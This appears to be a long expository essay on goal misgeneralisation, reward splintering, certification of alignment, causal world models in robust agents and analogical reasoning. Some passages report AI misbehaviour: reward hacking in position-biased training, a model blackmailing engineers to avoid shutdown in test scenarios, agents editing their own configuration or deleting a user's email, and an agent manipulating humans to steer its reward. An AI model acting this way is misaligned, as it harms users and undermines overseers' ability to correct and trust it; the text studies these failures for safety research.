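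In a test in a small grid world, when a policy walked to where the goal used to be, the agent explanation fitted its path millions of times better than the device explanation. When a policy had merely memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the calculated probability that it was goal-directed was 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

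The two failures need different remedies. A lost agent needs practice, but more practice on the original levels would not help an agent that runs past the coin, because running to the end is always rewarded there. The second agent is also potentially more dangerous, since it can use all its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

### Evidence from 2026

Experiments with language models have reproduced the CoinRun pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% right for the same model trained on shuffled options.

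Some models still did the maths even when they chose the wrong option. A language model acting as judge found that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the reasoning supported the right solution but the choice was wrong. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, gave 19%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training on shuffled options.

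The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but this is only mildly reassuring because "always choose A" is a crude proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the intended goal, for instance by writing code that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input.

Retraining doesn't always remove a wrong goal. Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled options, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of questions on other subjects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that learned to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then another. The agents kept valuing features of the first object even if the second object lacked them.

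The agents' preferences were also orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent picks up seems to depend on the details of the network and the objects, so a developer can't rely on a general rule.

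In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They taught a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on those from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B-labelled ones from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 left the model poor at those labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. Because the researchers planted these failures, the experiment shows that they are possible but not how common they are.

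The best evidence from a production system comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chat, but in fictional scenarios where the model could act through tools, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the training, which left the model to fall back on patterns from the text it first learned from. The model may therefore have failed to carry the right goal over to settings with tools, rather than learned a wrong goal from its safety training.

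### When the terms of a goal no longer fit

The CoinRun agent ran past a coin it could see. A different problem can arise when an agent revises its model of the world, because the new model may not contain the things its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent's goal may be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal.

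De Blanc works through a smaller case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The world hasn't changed at all, but the agent's utility function $U$, which gives a value to each state, covers only the four old cells. De Blanc's remedy is to find a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and to value each new state by what it maps to:

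$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s').$$

A search program picks the map that lets each model best predict the other's predictions. In the best map, each end cell maps to the matching end, and the new middle cell maps about half to the second old cell and half to the third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as hoped.

The same map gives a more doubtful result for a different goal. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left, the map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell only about 0.5. The map treats the old third cell as "next to the right-hand end", which is one reasonable reading, but the goal might have meant "two steps from the left-hand end". We can't tell from the structure of the two models which was intended.

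Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this approach because a reading is only a proxy for what happens outside the agent, as in the house with the lamp.

Stuart Armstrong's idea of *model splintering* covers cases where a familiar term still applies but no longer refers to a single thing. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of an assistant meant to make people happy. After each conversation, people click "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed", and the click determines the reward. The assistant learns that people who click "happy" also nearly always smile, so at first it doesn't matter whether it pursues clicks or smiles. Then it meets people who smile and leave before the survey, and bored people who click at random. "Happy" has now splintered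 into two features, clicking and smiling, and the training data are consistent with pursuing either.

Armstrong proposes a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Let each candidate reward $r$ have a weight $f(r)$, which is higher if $r$ is simple and fits the training data, and let $m(r)$ be the most that any policy could earn under $r$. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) - m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

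Suppose clicks and smiles are the two candidate goals, each with a weight of ½. Pestering people to click scores 1 for clicks and 0 for smiles, telling jokes scores 0 for clicks and 1 for smiles, and ordinary good service scores 0.8 for both. The best policy for each goal alone earns 1, but the best compromise, ordinary good service, earns 0.8, so the measure is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If one policy were best for both goals, the measure would be zero.

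The agent itself can also cause the splintering. Armstrong imagines an AI police officer whose goal is to enforce the law. During training the law is fixed, or changes for reasons outside the officer's control. Once the officer is powerful enough to influence legislation, it can meet its goal by changing the law.

### Why a certificate of alignment can expire

If an agent's goal can differ from what people wanted, passing a test today is limited evidence of how the agent will behave next year. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about "open-ended" systems, which keep producing outputs that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict. "Open-ended" here describes the agent, not its environment.

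Let $M_t$ be the observer's model of the system at time $t$, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A)$ be the alignment loss this model assigns to an output $A$, with lower values for outputs that fit human values better. An output counts as aligned if its expected loss is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t'})] \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t^*})] > \epsilon.$$

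An output at one time is acceptable, but a later one is not. For example, if the threshold for expected loss is 0.1, an assistant's actions might have an expected loss of 0.05 next month and 0.3 next year.

Sheth and colleagues point out that this does not follow from novelty alone. A program could compose ever stranger music without harming anyone. The formula defines what it means for a certificate to fail, but only evidence can show whether certificates do fail. They cite reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Another had been told to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its working memory filled up, and it began deleting its user's email. Any agent with limited capacity risks losing a condition on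 its task while still pursuing the task.

The formula also does not account for later outputs that are harmful in a way the observer at time $t$ would not recognise. Both losses come from the observer's model at that time, so the loss for such an output stays low and the certificate appears to hold.

An agent's certificate can also become invalid even if the agent doesn't change. The CoinRun agent had the same policy before and after the coin moved, and it would have passed any number of tests on the original levels.

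### Varied training, questions and caution

The most direct remedy is to break the misleading relation during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why a few training levels where the intended goal and another goal call for different actions may not be enough. In the paper, a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze, usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes and the return is always between 0 and 1. The average return of a mouse that always goes to the corner is then at most $\alpha$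 below the best possible. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop while the mouse still always goes to the corner. In the experiments with ordinary training on random mazes, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes for the mouse to learn to seek it.

Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse has the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse soon sees many of them. This worked when such mazes made up only 1% of the supply. But the adversary must be able to find or create these mazes, and the reward in them must be correct. In an open environment, developers don't know which relation will break. If their simulator has no railways, an adversary can't use it to produce the commuter's level crossing.

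Kutasov and colleagues tried teaching the model reasons for good behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A data set in which the model advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, despite being about one twenty-eighth the size, and it generalized better to other tests. This is encouraging because the advice was so unlike the test. However, the developers wrote both the advice data and the test, and they acknowledge that they can't list every scenario in which the model might go wrong.

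*Alignment via Generalization* proposes checking for this by holding back whole proxies from training, not just examples. A developer might train a coding model on some requirements and test it on others, which would expose a model that had learned only to satisfy the requirements it was trained on. But if all the requirements depend on the same relation, they will all fail at once when that relation stops holding.

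When features diverge, an agent could instead ask people what they meant. Armstrong suggests asking about the situations that best separate the leading candidate rewards. But the agent first has to notice that there is more than one candidate, and nothing in the CoinRun critic, which assigned no value to the coin, indicated this. And if a very capable agent can predict that one wording will lead people to endorse clicks and another will lead them to endorse smiles, it can choose its own reward by choosing which question to ask. People could label some questions as manipulative, but Armstrong concedes that a powerful enough agent could steer those labels too.

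A conservative assistant can choose a policy without asking people what they want. It would judge each policy by its worst score under any candidate reward and so choose ordinary good service, which scores 0.8 on both clicks and smiles. This protects people only if what they want is among the candidates. For example, a charming assistant that never solves anyone's problem might also score 0.8 on both. Adding more candidates makes it less likely that what people want is left out, but eventually every policy does badly under at least one of them, including doing nothing. A heating program that switches itself off in January until someone clarifies its goal, for instance, will leave the owner colder than the lamp did.

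## What an agent must have learned in order to withstand change

An agent that has the right goal and is told exactly what has changed in its environment must still work out which action is now best. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent can do this reliably across a large enough set of changes only if it has learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The lower the agent's regret, the more accurate the model must be, and for an agent that always decides optimally the model is exact. The result was not obvious beforehand, because many AI systems cope with new conditions without explicit causal reasoning, and good rules of thumb might have been enough.

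### What the theorem assumes

The agent may observe some of the variables in its environment. It then makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Each variable has finitely many possible values. The variables must include every common cause of any two of them, but the agent doesn't have to observe every variable.

The theorem requires that the decision not affect any variable that influences the utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but a thermostat fails it because it changes the temperature. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent with one option that is always best would not need to know anything about the environment. Whoever extracts the model from the agent must know the utility function. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments.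 The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

The changes are distribution shifts caused by mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables. A *local intervention* alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, for instance by fixing its value, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random. The agent must keep its regret below a bound $\delta$ under every such mixture.

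The agent receives a description of the shift and has to choose a policy without practising in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a certain treatment and can't first try out random decisions. In the terms used here, the theorem is therefore about generalisation, not adaptation.

### Reading a probability off a baker's decisions

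The proof is a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's decisions alone. An invented example with two variables shows how it works. Each morning a baker decides whether to bake a second batch of bread, which earns 60 euros if the square outside is busy and loses 40 euros if it is quiet. Let $X = 1$ if a tourist coach comes that day and $Y = 1$ if the square is busy. If the chance of a busy square is $s$, the second batch earns on average

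$$60s - 40(1 - s) = 100s - 40,$$

so it is worth baking when $s$ is above 0.4.

An observer knows these payoffs and sees the baker's decisions, but never sees the coaches or the square. The observer wants to know how likely the square is to be busy if a coach comes, $p = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$.

The town council announces that it will send a coach every day. The baker bakes the second batch, so the observer learns only that $p$ is above 0.4.

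The next step is to mix sending a coach with an intervention that would change the baker's decision, such as closing the square. The council announces that it will draw lots each day, sending a coach with probability $q$ and closing the square otherwise. The baker knows $q$ but has to decide before the draw. The chance of a busy square is now $qp$, so the baker should bake only if $qp > 0.4$.

The observer then asks for the baker's decision at many values of $q$. Suppose the baker doesn't bake at $q = 0.49$ but does at $q = 0.51$. The decision flips at about $q = 0.5$, so $0.5p \approx 0.4$ and $p \approx 0.8$.

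Two more flips complete the model. If the council stops all coaches, the baker doesn't bake, so the alternative must make baking worthwhile, such as a street festival that fills the square.

| With probability $q$ | Otherwise | Decision flips at | Equation at the flip | Chance of a busy square, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a coach | Close the square | $q = 0.5$ | $0.5p = 0.4$ | 0.8 |
| Stop all coaches | Hold a festival | $q = 0.75$ | $0.75p + 0.25 = 0.4$ | 0.2 |
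| Change nothing | Close the square | $q = 0.8$ | $0.8p = 0.4$ | 0.5 |

Sending or stopping coaches changes the chance of a busy square, so the causal graph has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. We can also work out from the last row how often coaches normally come. If they come on a share $c$ of days, then $0.8c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.5$, so $c$ is one half. We can infer this number from the baker's decisions even though the baker's earnings don't depend directly on the coaches.

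The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, until it has covered every variable that affects the utility. It recovers nothing about variables that don't affect it, such as the number of pigeons a crowd attracts.

### Agents that make small mistakes

A real baker might ignore an average loss of 5 euros a day, and so could change decision anywhere between $q = 0.44$ and $q = 0.56$. The observer would then infer that a coach makes the square busy with a probability somewhere between 71% and 91%. If the baker tolerates a loss of only 1 euro a day, the range narrows to 78% to 82%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret bound.

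The procedure may miss weak causal relations altogether. If a coach raised the chance of a busy square only from 48% to 52%, the decisions of a baker who tolerates a 5-euro loss might not show it. The procedure includes an arrow only if the errors can't explain the difference, so it doesn't add false ones.

They also prove the converse, that an agent with the exact model can find the best policy for any utility that depends on the same variables, after any announced change to those variables' mechanisms. If the agent's model is slightly inaccurate, its regret will be small.

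To test the extraction, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They built each agent by computing the best decisions from the true environment and then allowing errors, so the experiment shows that the extraction tolerates mistakes, but not that trained agents approach the required robustness.

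### Many goals in a fixed environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent acts over many steps in an environment that has finitely many states and rules that never change. The agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

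$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction again depends on finding the point where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a door opens on 90% of pushes. An observer asks the agent to push it 100 times and to bet, through its first action, on whether the door will open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A capable agent bets on "more" when $k$ is 80 and on "at most" when $k$ is 95, switching near 90. For this door and a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives an error bound of 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101.

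An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a model of the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent behaves optimally, its behaviour places no useful limits on what those probabilities could be. Planning over several steps does require such a model.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. The condition therefore seems stricter than necessary for extracting the model, at least in a small environment.

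Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. The extended result also requires the agent to master fewer goals, but the environment's rules still never change.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach many goals in a fixed environment than to cope with change. Richens and colleagues point out that in a fixed environment, the agent need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. In a town where nothing changes, a baker only has to know that coaches and crowds come on the same days. Once the council starts sending and stopping coaches, the baker must also know whether the coaches bring the crowds.

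### Decisions that change the surroundings

The baker's bread doesn't affect how busy the square is, but most agents act to change something. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that a robust agent must have learned the causal model even when its decisions affect the variables that determine its utility.

In one of their examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some whenever it uses the sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. An observer can still find the points where the agent's decision flips, but needs to know more beforehand. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop version of the work, assumes that the agent decides optimally under every shift. It also assumes that the observer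 knows all the variables, the causal arrows in the immediate neighbourhood of the decision, and the probabilities for every variable that the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and could then recover how likely rain is in each month.

So the procedure doesn't recover the part of the model that describes the direct effects of the agent's own actions. In an open environment, these effects can change too. For example, a blocked nozzle can stop the sprinkler from wetting the grass.

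### Changes that nobody announces

In all the results so far, the observer states the shift or the goal, and the agent responds. Richens and Everitt argue that unannounced shifts can only be harder. An agent that copes without an announcement could also cope with one by ignoring it, so their theorem applies to this agent too. But the argument leaves open how the agent would find out about the shift. A baker who hasn't heard about the lottery has no reason to change anything until the square has been empty for several days.

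Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to infer the change from their own experience. At the start of each episode, the environment takes on one of several hidden conditions, called domains, and keeps it until the episode ends. Suppose two domains require different actions in the same state, and every good policy passes through that state. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both domains, its memory in that state must differ between them.

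As a simple example of the bound, suppose the agent always reaches the state, loses 10 points for a wrong action there, and loses at most 1 point on average. Ignoring discounting, it must choose correctly at least 90% of the time in each domain. Its memories in the two domains must then differ by at least $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, but in half of the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Always committing to one arm gives 50% success. A network without memory reached only 19%, because contradictory training signals often kept it from committing to either arm. A network that saw its last three steps reached 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry information between steps, reached 75% and 78%. A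 memoryless network reached 100% when its input included whether the controls were swapped. However, a recurrent network given the same information reached only 78%, so the recurrent networks' shortfall may have more to do with training than with missing information.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the domain from the networks' internal states. On the first visit to the fork, their accuracy was no better than chance for any network. Once an agent had entered an arm and come back, accuracy rose to at least 97% for the networks with memory but stayed at 50% for the one without.

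The first visit also shows a limit of the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for the domain it is in, a policy chosen with the domain already known. Nothing in the corridor distinguishes the two domains, so on a first visit no agent can have different memories for them, and none can be as close to optimal as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't account for the performance an agent loses while finding out what has changed, which an agent in an open environment has to do repeatedly.

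An agent's memory can distinguish domains without modeling them. In ForkWorld, a single bit for "controls swapped" would be enough. A second theorem shows that one can decode approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do at extra one-step test goals. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the value of a one-step goal is itself a prediction about the next state.

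In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar result for agents whose regret is low only on average. If such an agent faces a mixture of tasks, it must have persistent internal variables that track the current regime. The agent in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses this kind of information to plan. It keeps a probability for each combination of state and domain, and updates its plan as these probabilities change. Standard planning methods for partially observed environments still work with these probabilities, but the agent must start with a set of possible domains.

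### Whether the agent uses the model

Suppose the baker knows nothing about coaches and follows a card that lists what to do after each announcement. If the card is correct, an observer will extract the same 80% from it. So an agent does not necessarily use the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They want to recover how the environment actually works, not the agent's own model of it. Older theorems can assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random, but no procedure could recover the environment's true probabilities from such an agent. If one assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers that model.

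The reply is enough for conclusions about what agents can achieve. Whoever wrote the card needed to know the 80%, so an agent with no way to get this information can't be robust, whatever its design.

But how the agent uses the information matters when a mechanism changes. Suppose the coach company switches to smaller coaches, and the square is now busy on only half of the days when one comes. A baker who reasons from a model changes one number and works out that the first flip in the table moves from 0.5 to $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, while a baker with a card has to correct every entry that involves coaches. Both bakers were equally robust before the change, and the theorems can't distinguish them.

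### Learning the model, and variables outside it

The theorems also don't explain how to learn the model. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn it, but that the incentive doesn't help if the training data don't determine the model. For example, a baker with only a diary of past days would see that coaches and crowds go together, but couldn't tell whether coaches bring crowds or coach companies choose days when the square will be busy anyway. If the council stops all coaches, the chance of a busy square falls to 20% in the first case and stays at 50% in the second. Baking then loses 20 euros a day on average in the first case, and not baking gives up an average of 10 euros a day in the second. Watching the square for a few days after the coaches stop would help the baker tell which case is true, but a longer diary of days before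 the ban wouldn't.

The theorem also requires far more than is realistic, since no real agent will face every mixture of interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but less of it. For example, a baker who only has to cope with festivals and closures doesn't need to know about coaches.

The theorem doesn't cover shifts that change the list of variables, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. Before the level crossing opened, even a perfectly robust commuter didn't need to know anything about the train timetable. The theorem would require this knowledge only if someone had already listed the crossing as a variable whose value was always "absent" until then. The other theorems have the same limit because they also assume a fixed set of possible states and actions.

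None of these theorems covers what a commuter who has never come across a level crossing could learn about one from waiting at a drawbridge, which also stops traffic at certain times.

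## Acting in an unknown scene by abstract similarity

A commuter who has waited at a drawbridge knows that ships make the bridge open, that the open bridge stops traffic, and that a shipping schedule shows when to avoid the bridge. At a level crossing, trains might have the same role as ships. If so, there should be a train timetable to check, even though no timetable appears in the commuter's records of past journeys.

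Xu and Ren hold that an agent in an open environment has to work this way, using similarity "on some abstract level" to deal with new problems. Some version of this must be true, because if a new problem had nothing in common with earlier ones, past experience would give no reason to prefer one action to another. It is hard to say which similarities matter. The level crossing looks more like the entrance to a car park, which also has a striped barrier, but a commuter who relied on that resemblance would wrongly look for a ticket machine.

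### Four levels of generalisation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks systems by how far they can go beyond the situations they have already met.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations without any uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game |
| Local | New cases from a known distribution | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
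| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks across many domains | Humans |

Xu and Ren suggest that Chollet may implicitly assume an abstract similarity between the known and the unknown. The assumption is explicit at the highest level, extreme generalisation, which Chollet defines as handling new tasks that share only "abstract commonalities" with earlier situations. The similarity is much more concrete at the local level, where a new photograph of a cat, for example, shows much the same fur and ears as the old ones.

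Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. If a robot opens a kind of lock it has never met because its developer wrote a rule for such locks, the developer did the generalising. In Chollet's view, new levels of the game CoinRun test only local generalisation because they are fresh samples from a known distribution. Chollet wrote in 2019 that arguably no AI system had reached even broad generalisation, but that judgement predates today's general-purpose models.

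### Matching relations and carrying over what follows

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for how people draw an analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, calls the familiar scene the base and the new one the target. An *attribute* describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A *relation* joins two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation joins other relations, for example

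$$\text{CAUSE}\,[\text{ATTRACTS}(\text{sun}, \text{planet}),\ \text{REVOLVES}(\text{planet}, \text{sun})].$$

Suppose a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system. The listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, then uses three rules to decide what carries over. The first is to discard attributes, so the listener does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow. The second is to try to keep relations, so the electron revolves around the nucleus. The third, the *systematicity principle*, is to prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the first relation, because mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another and temperature plays no part in that system.

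*Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1991) tested this preference in three experiments. A later review, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), lists it as a hallmark of how people map one scene onto another.

Gentner calls a match "mere appearance" when two things share attributes but not relations. A sunflower looks like the sun, but the resemblance explains nothing about sunflowers. For the commuter, the car park barrier is a mere-appearance match to the level crossing. The drawbridge shares few attributes with the crossing but has the same relations.

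The review describes three stages in using an old case. The first is to retrieve it from memory. The second is to map it onto the new scene, which can produce *candidate inferences*, facts about the old case that have no counterpart in the new scene yet. The commuter has paired ships with trains and the bridge with the barrier, so the shipping schedule suggests that the trains also run on a schedule. The third stage is to evaluate the result. The inferences must fit the shared structure, must not contradict what the commuter already knows about the crossing, and should help the commuter arrive on time.

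Analogy gives an agent a way to add a variable that nobody had listed, which meta-causal models and the theorems on robust agents do not provide. The agent can add the variable only if something in an old scene played the same role. If a journey depended on a kind of cause unlike any the commuter had met, the commuter could not find it by analogy.

People often fail to retrieve a relevant case from memory. In one study that Gentner describes, participants had to argue persuasively by analogy about scenarios that resembled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. The commuter at the crossing may therefore think of the car park first. Retrieving cases by surface similarity is less harmful than it sounds, because surface and relational similarity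 often occur together in ordinary life. Experts also get better at retrieving cases by their relations.

### Levers matched by colour and by causal role

Suppose a robot has learned to get out of a locked room that has a red lever and a blue lever. A bolt attached to the red lever blocks the blue one. Pushing the red lever pulls the bolt back, and pushing the blue lever then unlocks the door. In a new room, the bolt is attached to the blue lever and blocks the red one. The robot has three moves before the room resets.

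If the robot matches levers by colour, it will push the red lever, then the blue one, then the door. The red lever doesn't move, the blue one only draws the bolt, and the door is still locked when the robot runs out of moves.

If the robot matches the levers by causal role, it starts from the relation it can see. BLOCKS(red, blue) in the old room corresponds to BLOCKS(blue, red) in the new one, so the old red lever maps to the new blue lever, and the old blue lever to the new red one. The robot then carries over the rest of the old structure and pushes the blue lever, then the red lever, then the door. It is still guessing that the red lever unlocks this door, but it can check part of the mapping after the first push. If the red lever doesn't come free, the mapping is wrong.

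Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Cross-Mapped Analogies*, call an analogy "cross-mapped" when similarity between the objects conflicts with the match in relations. Gentner reports in her review that people find mapping harder when objects that don't correspond look alike.

If the colours and roles had agreed, the robot's success would not have shown which match it used. Researchers who study animal behaviour face the same problem, and they solve it by changing the layout of a task. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes experiments in which an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a trap in it. An animal could choose a side by how far the food is from each opening, without understanding the trap. Capuchin monkeys generally struggled, and the few that succeeded after long practice kept making errors that suggested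 they did not understand the trap. Some chimpanzees chose the correct side almost immediately in different layouts, though researchers disagree about whether this shows causal understanding.

Structure mapping also depends on how the agent describes the scene. As Gentner points out, one can always rewrite a relation as an attribute. If the robot recorded the first room as having the single property "red-blocks-blue", the first rule would discard the fact the robot needed. The theory explains how to use a good description, but not how a robot would get one from camera images.

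### The lock-opening experiments

Experiments from 2018 and 2019 tested whether people and machines transfer causal structure between rooms like these. In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) gave 240 students a computer game with seven levers and a door. The students had to discover that only the grey levers mattered and that the white ones never moved. Each attempt consisted of three actions, and then the room reset. Each lever could be pushed or pulled, so with the door there were 15 possible actions and 3,375 possible sequences, of which only two or three opened the door. Students had 30 attempts to find all the solutions in a room.

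In a *common-cause* room, one grey lever has to move first. It frees all the other grey levers, and any of these unlocks the door. In a *common-effect* room, any of several grey levers frees one last lever, which unlocks the door. The levers' positions change from room to room, but the structure stays the same.

Four groups of 40 students practised in six rooms with three grey levers and then moved to a room with four levers. Students who had practised on the same causal structure as the new room needed fewer attempts than those who had practised on the other structure. Based on the reported test statistics, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations in the common-cause room and 0.95 in the common-effect room. The analysis did not compare either group with students who had not practised, so practice on the same structure may have helped, practice on the other structure may have hurt,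 or both.

In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) then trained several standard reinforcement learners on the task. These agents had much more practice than the students, with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through all the rooms. The paper's supplement (2020) gives the average number of attempts they needed by the end of training in rooms with four grey levers. An ideal player needs only four attempts, and an average of 700 means the agent never found all the solutions.

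| Learner | Common cause, from scratch | Common cause, after three-lever practice | Common effect, from scratch | Common effect, after three-lever practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 6.6 | 658.5 | 36.2 | 510.6 |
| PPO | 8.8 | 77.5 | 121.1 | 700.0 |
| A2C | 27.2 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 657.2 |

Practice on the same structure with fewer levers made these agents worse, in most cases drastically. A2C may be an exception in the common-cause rooms, because another table in the supplement gives 24.7 attempts after practice, which would be a small improvement.

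How much practice hurt also depended on the reward. When PPO lost points for pushing levers that could not move, it needed 7.1 attempts from scratch and 7.3 after practice in the common-cause rooms. Even this good result is weak evidence of abstraction, because the four-lever rooms had only five arrangements, and an agent that goes through them 200 times can learn each one separately.

#### A learner that remembers structures

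Edmonds and colleagues also built an agent that keeps beliefs about which features, such as colour and position, belong to levers that move, and about which causal structures have opened doors before. The agent scores an action by multiplying the two beliefs. In an invented example, if a grey lever has an 80% chance of moving and pushing it fits the favoured structure at 50%, the score is 0.4. A white lever that fits equally well but has only a 5% chance of moving scores 0.025.

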